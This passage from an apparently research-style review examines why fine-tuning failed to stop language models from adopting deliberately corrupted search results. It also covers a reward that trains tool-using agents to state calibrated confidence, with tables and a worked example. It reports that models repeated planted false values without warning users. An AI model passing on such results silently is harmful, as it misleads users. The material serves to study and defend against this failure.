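The examples may have taught the models what to answer without teaching them how to check search results. The training sessions came from a version of Qwen3-30B that does not write out separate reasoning. If a session goes straight from a result naming Scholz to the answer "Merz", the model isn't trained on any explanation of why the result was wrong. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' more successful training answers began by correcting the false equation. Comparing models trained on sessions with and without a written check would test this.

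The source of the examples may matter too. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that in SFT, a model imitates another model's sessions instead of learning from the situations its own actions create. Adoption rose in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B after SFT on Qwen's sessions. But their DPO examples also came from Qwen, and DPO lowered adoption in both, so the source of the examples can't be the whole explanation.

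The mixture of examples could also have set the rate of copying. About 75% of the sessions in SFT with resistance had clean results, so a model that couldn't tell clean results from corrupted ones would fit this set best by following a result 75% of the time. The three models' adoption rates narrowed from 67–83% before training to 72–79% after. This may be a coincidence. If the mixture were the main cause, training only on clean runs should have clearly raised adoption in every model, but Gemma's fell.

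The models also often lacked the fact they needed. Without search, Qwen3-30B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, GPT-OSS-20B 37.6% and Gemma-4-31B 54.9%. The corrupted results never contained the correct answer, so on many questions the models could at best have declined to answer. However, missing knowledge doesn't explain why Qwen's override rate was no lower after SFT with resistance, because that rate covers only questions the model could usually answer.

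The artificial errors are probably a bigger problem for transfer to real tools than for this test, at least for GRPO, where training and evaluation used the same kinds of corruption. In real searches, often only some results are wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved text, but it does not establish how the trained model responds when four of five results are wrong instead of one.

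Scale is the least tested explanation. The resistance set had only 64 examples of resistance, compared with the roughly 1,000 examples that Yoran and colleagues used with irrelevant passages. The models had 20 to 31 billion parameters, and the adapters changed only their attention layers. More data, larger models or training all the weights might give better results. But more examples might not help if they had the same faults. Wang and colleagues lost some of the benefit of good plans even with thousands of examples.

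### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer could instead train the model to report how likely its answer is to be right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with tool-using agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They aimed for calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

They first measured how confident Qwen2.5-3B was in its wrong answers. They compared the model without a tool, with a tool and a prompt, and with a tool after reinforcement learning (RL), using only questions that all three versions got wrong.

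| Mean confidence in wrong answers (%) | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025, code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a failed program produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. But the search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, which could explain part of the difference. Even with code, the model was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers after RL.

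This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that models repeat wrong code outputs. Xuan and colleagues' code tool ran programs normally and showed any error messages, while Yang and colleagues altered the output of programs that had run successfully.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their preferred reward, leaving out a penalty for bad formatting, was

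*R* = 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a right answer

*R* = −*β*₂*q*² for a wrong answer

With *β*₁ = *β*₂, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the answer's real chance of being right. For example, if both coefficients are 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% gives an average reward of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for a confidence of 100% and 0.60 for a confidence of zero.

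A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. An earlier reward lacked this gap. It gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared difference between that score and *q*, so both earned 0 if the model stated zero confidence. That reward reduced Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions, to 0.027, but accuracy fell to 21.2%, from 34.8% with ordinary Search-R1 training.

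The next table compares ordinary Search-R1 training with the preferred reward on SimpleQA-verified, which was not in the training data. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Search-R1 → new reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
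|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 → 36.6 | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 → 40.9 | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 → 41.8 | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

Calibration error fell by 63% to 69%, with almost no change in accuracy. Simply rescaling the confidence figures helped much less, lowering Qwen2.5-3B's error only to 0.583. On the two question sets used in training, calibration error fell by 23% to 59%, and changes in accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +8.2 points.

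The models had trained with a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues report that calibration also improved when the models used live web search, with accuracy within a point of ordinary Search-R1 training. The reward also improved calibration in a separate agent that solved mathematics problems with code, though errors remained high on the hardest problems. Because that agent was separate, the result is better evidence that the reward is useful in another field than that a skill learned from search transfers.

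### Why better confidence leaves errors in place

A model can become well calibrated without changing any answer. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, and 40 are wrong because it copied incorrect search results. If it states 95% confidence each time, its calibration error is 0.35. If it states 60% each time, its calibration error falls to zero, but the user still gets the same 40 wrong answers.

In this example, the confidence figure can't show which answers are wrong. Xuan and colleagues' models had higher AUROC scores, which means their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers did not corrupt search results or measure adoption, so their study doesn't show how confident the models would be in a plausible false result they could not check. Confidence learned with one search engine could also be too high with a less reliable one.

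Still, Yang and colleagues found that nearly all their models adopted wrong values without warning the user, and accurate confidence scores would address that failure. Software could also use a low score to trigger another search or withhold the answer. Whether that removed errors would depend on what the second search found and how many right answers the software withheld.
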